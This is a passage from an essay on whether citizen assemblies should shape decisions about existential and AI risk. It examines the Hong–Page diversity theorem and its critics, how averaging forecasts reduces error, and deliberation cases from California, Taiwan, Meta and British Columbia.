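Cremer and Kemp criticize the techno-utopian approach and therefore want the public to take part in decisions about existential risk. They suggest surveys and assemblies in which citizens from around the world discuss the futures they prefer. Researchers' policy recommendations would have to pass through such assemblies and win approval from a wider group of ordinary people, who would bear the risks.

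One of their reasons is that democratic groups should make better judgments. They rely on the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who argues that inclusive democracies can be expected to choose more wisely than a few wise people. Her argument builds on Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 theorem, widely known by the slogan "diversity trumps ability".

Hong and Page imagined people looking for the best of many solutions to a problem. Each person starts from one solution, moves to better ones by their own method, and gets stuck when that method finds no improvement. In a group, the next person continues from where the last one got stuck. The table gives an invented example with four solutions, worth 40, 60, 80 and 100 points.

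| Starting solution | Where Ana gets stuck | Where Ben gets stuck | Where Carla gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 60 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 80 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 95 | 80 | 80 |

Ana is the best individual, but a team of two people who think exactly like her still averages 95, because both get stuck at 80. Ben and Carla are much worse individually, but together they always reach 100. For example, Ben gets from 40 to 60, and Carla continues from there to 100.

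Hong and Page proved that something similar happens whenever certain assumptions hold. Everyone must agree on which solutions are better and recognise a better one when they see it. The problem must be hard enough that no individual always finds the best solution. For every solution except the best, somebody in the population must be able to improve on it. If the population is large enough, a randomly drawn group of suitable size will then outperform an equally large group of the best individuals. The best individuals in a huge population will approach the problem in nearly the same way, so they get stuck on the same solutions.

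In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson found an error in the statement of the theorem. She argued that the corrected version is close to trivial, because its assumptions guarantee that a large random group can always find the best solution, while the comparison group consists of copies of one person who sometimes cannot. Thompson also argued that the random groups in Hong and Page's computer simulations succeeded because of randomness, not diversity.

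The philosopher Daniel Singer disputed the last point in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), arguing that the random groups did well because their members searched in different ways. But Patrick Grim and colleagues found in the same year that the result depends on the kind of problem. In Hong and Page's simulations, the value of one solution did not help predict the value of the next. When Grim's team gave neighbouring solutions more similar values, so that skill at one part of a problem was useful elsewhere, groups of the best performers could do better than random ones.

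Even if the theorem is correct and interesting, it does not fit extinction estimates well. Nobody can inspect two extinction estimates and recognise which is closer to the truth, the way Ben can see that 60 is better than 40. People also disagree about which outcomes are best, so a group that includes both AI enthusiasts and people who want to stop AI is not searching for the same thing. Finally, the theorem is about people who solve problems in different ways, and people of different races and sexes may or may not do so.

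Cremer and Kemp's summary, that diverse groups are more accurate even when each member is less accurate, is therefore too strong. A simpler result, which Page has also made popular, applies directly to estimates. When a group averages its members' estimates:

(group's error)² = average of members' (errors)² − average of members' (distances from the group's average)²

Suppose the true risk is 10% and three people estimate 4%, 6% and 14%. Each is off by at least 4 points, but their average is 8%, only 2 points too low. If the person who said 14% is replaced by someone who says 6%, the new member is exactly as inaccurate as the old one, but the average falls to 5.3%, which is 4.7 points too low. The first group does better because one member's overestimate partly offsets the others' underestimates.

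Diversity does not help if it comes only from worse estimates. If someone who estimated 90% joined the first group, its average would rise to 28.5%. Adding members who see more risk would improve a company board's average estimate if the board had been underestimating the risk, but could worsen it if the board had been right. The formula can't show which is true of any actual board.

Cremer and Kemp have a better argument that does not need the theorem, which is that voters would guard against extreme proposals, such as sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny increase in the chance of a magnificent future. This depends on voters refusing certain risks, which they can do without being better forecasters. They may also block useful things. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that many people consider the public far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

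### Public deliberation about AI

California ran one of the largest recent exercises on AI. In May 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom opened the state's online programme, Engaged California, to every resident, and his office announced a report on the results in October. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the three themes with the most support were holding AI companies accountable for the harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules on where and how people can use AI safely. One participant suggested testing models for bias before release, and another wanted to make companies "open up their black box".

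These are mostly demands about responsibility and present-day harms. They do not show how likely the participants thought a catastrophe was, so nobody can compare them with lab leaders' estimates of extinction risk. The programme was also open to anyone, so it was not a minipublic. People who already had strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to take part, whereas a lottery would also have reached people who had never thought about it.

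Newsom's office said the recommendations would help guide policy decisions, which leaves the state free to reject them. California had already passed SB 53, a law on transparency in frontier AI, so it is not evidence that the participants changed anything.

Taiwan is a clearer case of a decision that followed deliberation, though on a much narrower subject. In March 2024 its digital ministry texted people at random, inviting them to discuss fraud and false information online, including advertisements that used deepfakes of well-known people. About 450 took part in small online groups. In July the legislature passed a law that required platforms to check who was paying for advertisements. The government was already keen to act against fraud, so the law might have passed anyway. Audrey Tang, the minister at the time, still discusses such methods, most recently with Frazier (2026) in *Citizens’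 Assemblies in AI Governance*.

AI companies have also consulted the public. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum where more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave, including whether a chatbot should use what it remembers from a person's past conversations. The forum was not about whether Meta should build more powerful models. An organiser who chooses the question can hold a fair discussion and still leave out the most important decision.

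The Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. The campaign published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 and was still designing the assemblies in September. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments.

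An assembly on the pace of AI would face harder problems than the one in Dallas. Its members would need to understand a technology that changes within months, and the experts who briefed them would disagree about basic facts. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants spent weeks on the arguments and hardly changed their minds. Citizens could still use their values to decide how much risk to accept, without having to settle the experts' dispute. For instance, they could support a release if the chance of catastrophe were below 1 in 10,000 but not if it were 1 in 100.

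### Advice and authority

Most of these procedures produce advice, which decision makers can ignore. Cremer and Kemp cite France's Citizens' Convention for Climate as an example of what assemblies can recommend. President Emmanuel Macron promised in 2019 to pass on the convention's proposals "without filter", but he rejected some of the 149 that the citizens produced, and the climate law of 2021 weakened or left out many others.

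A government can give an assembly more power by committing to act on its recommendation before knowing what it will be. British Columbia promised to hold a referendum on whatever voting system its assembly of about 160 citizens recommended. It kept that promise in 2005, and 57.7% of voters supported the assembly's proposal. The old system stayed because the government had set the threshold at 60%.

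An AI company could make a similar commitment, such as delaying any model if an outside panel's median risk estimate exceeded a published limit. Executives would then find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome estimate by deciding that the panel had misunderstood the problem. But a company can usually change a rule it sets for itself, and the pressure to do so would be greatest when a rival was about to release a better model. Only a law or an enforceable contract would take away that choice.

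AI companies or governments that set up an assembly may choose its questions. An assembly independent of both, as Landemore proposes, can ask whether companies should build the next model at all, but it cannot stop them unless a government agrees to enforce its answer.
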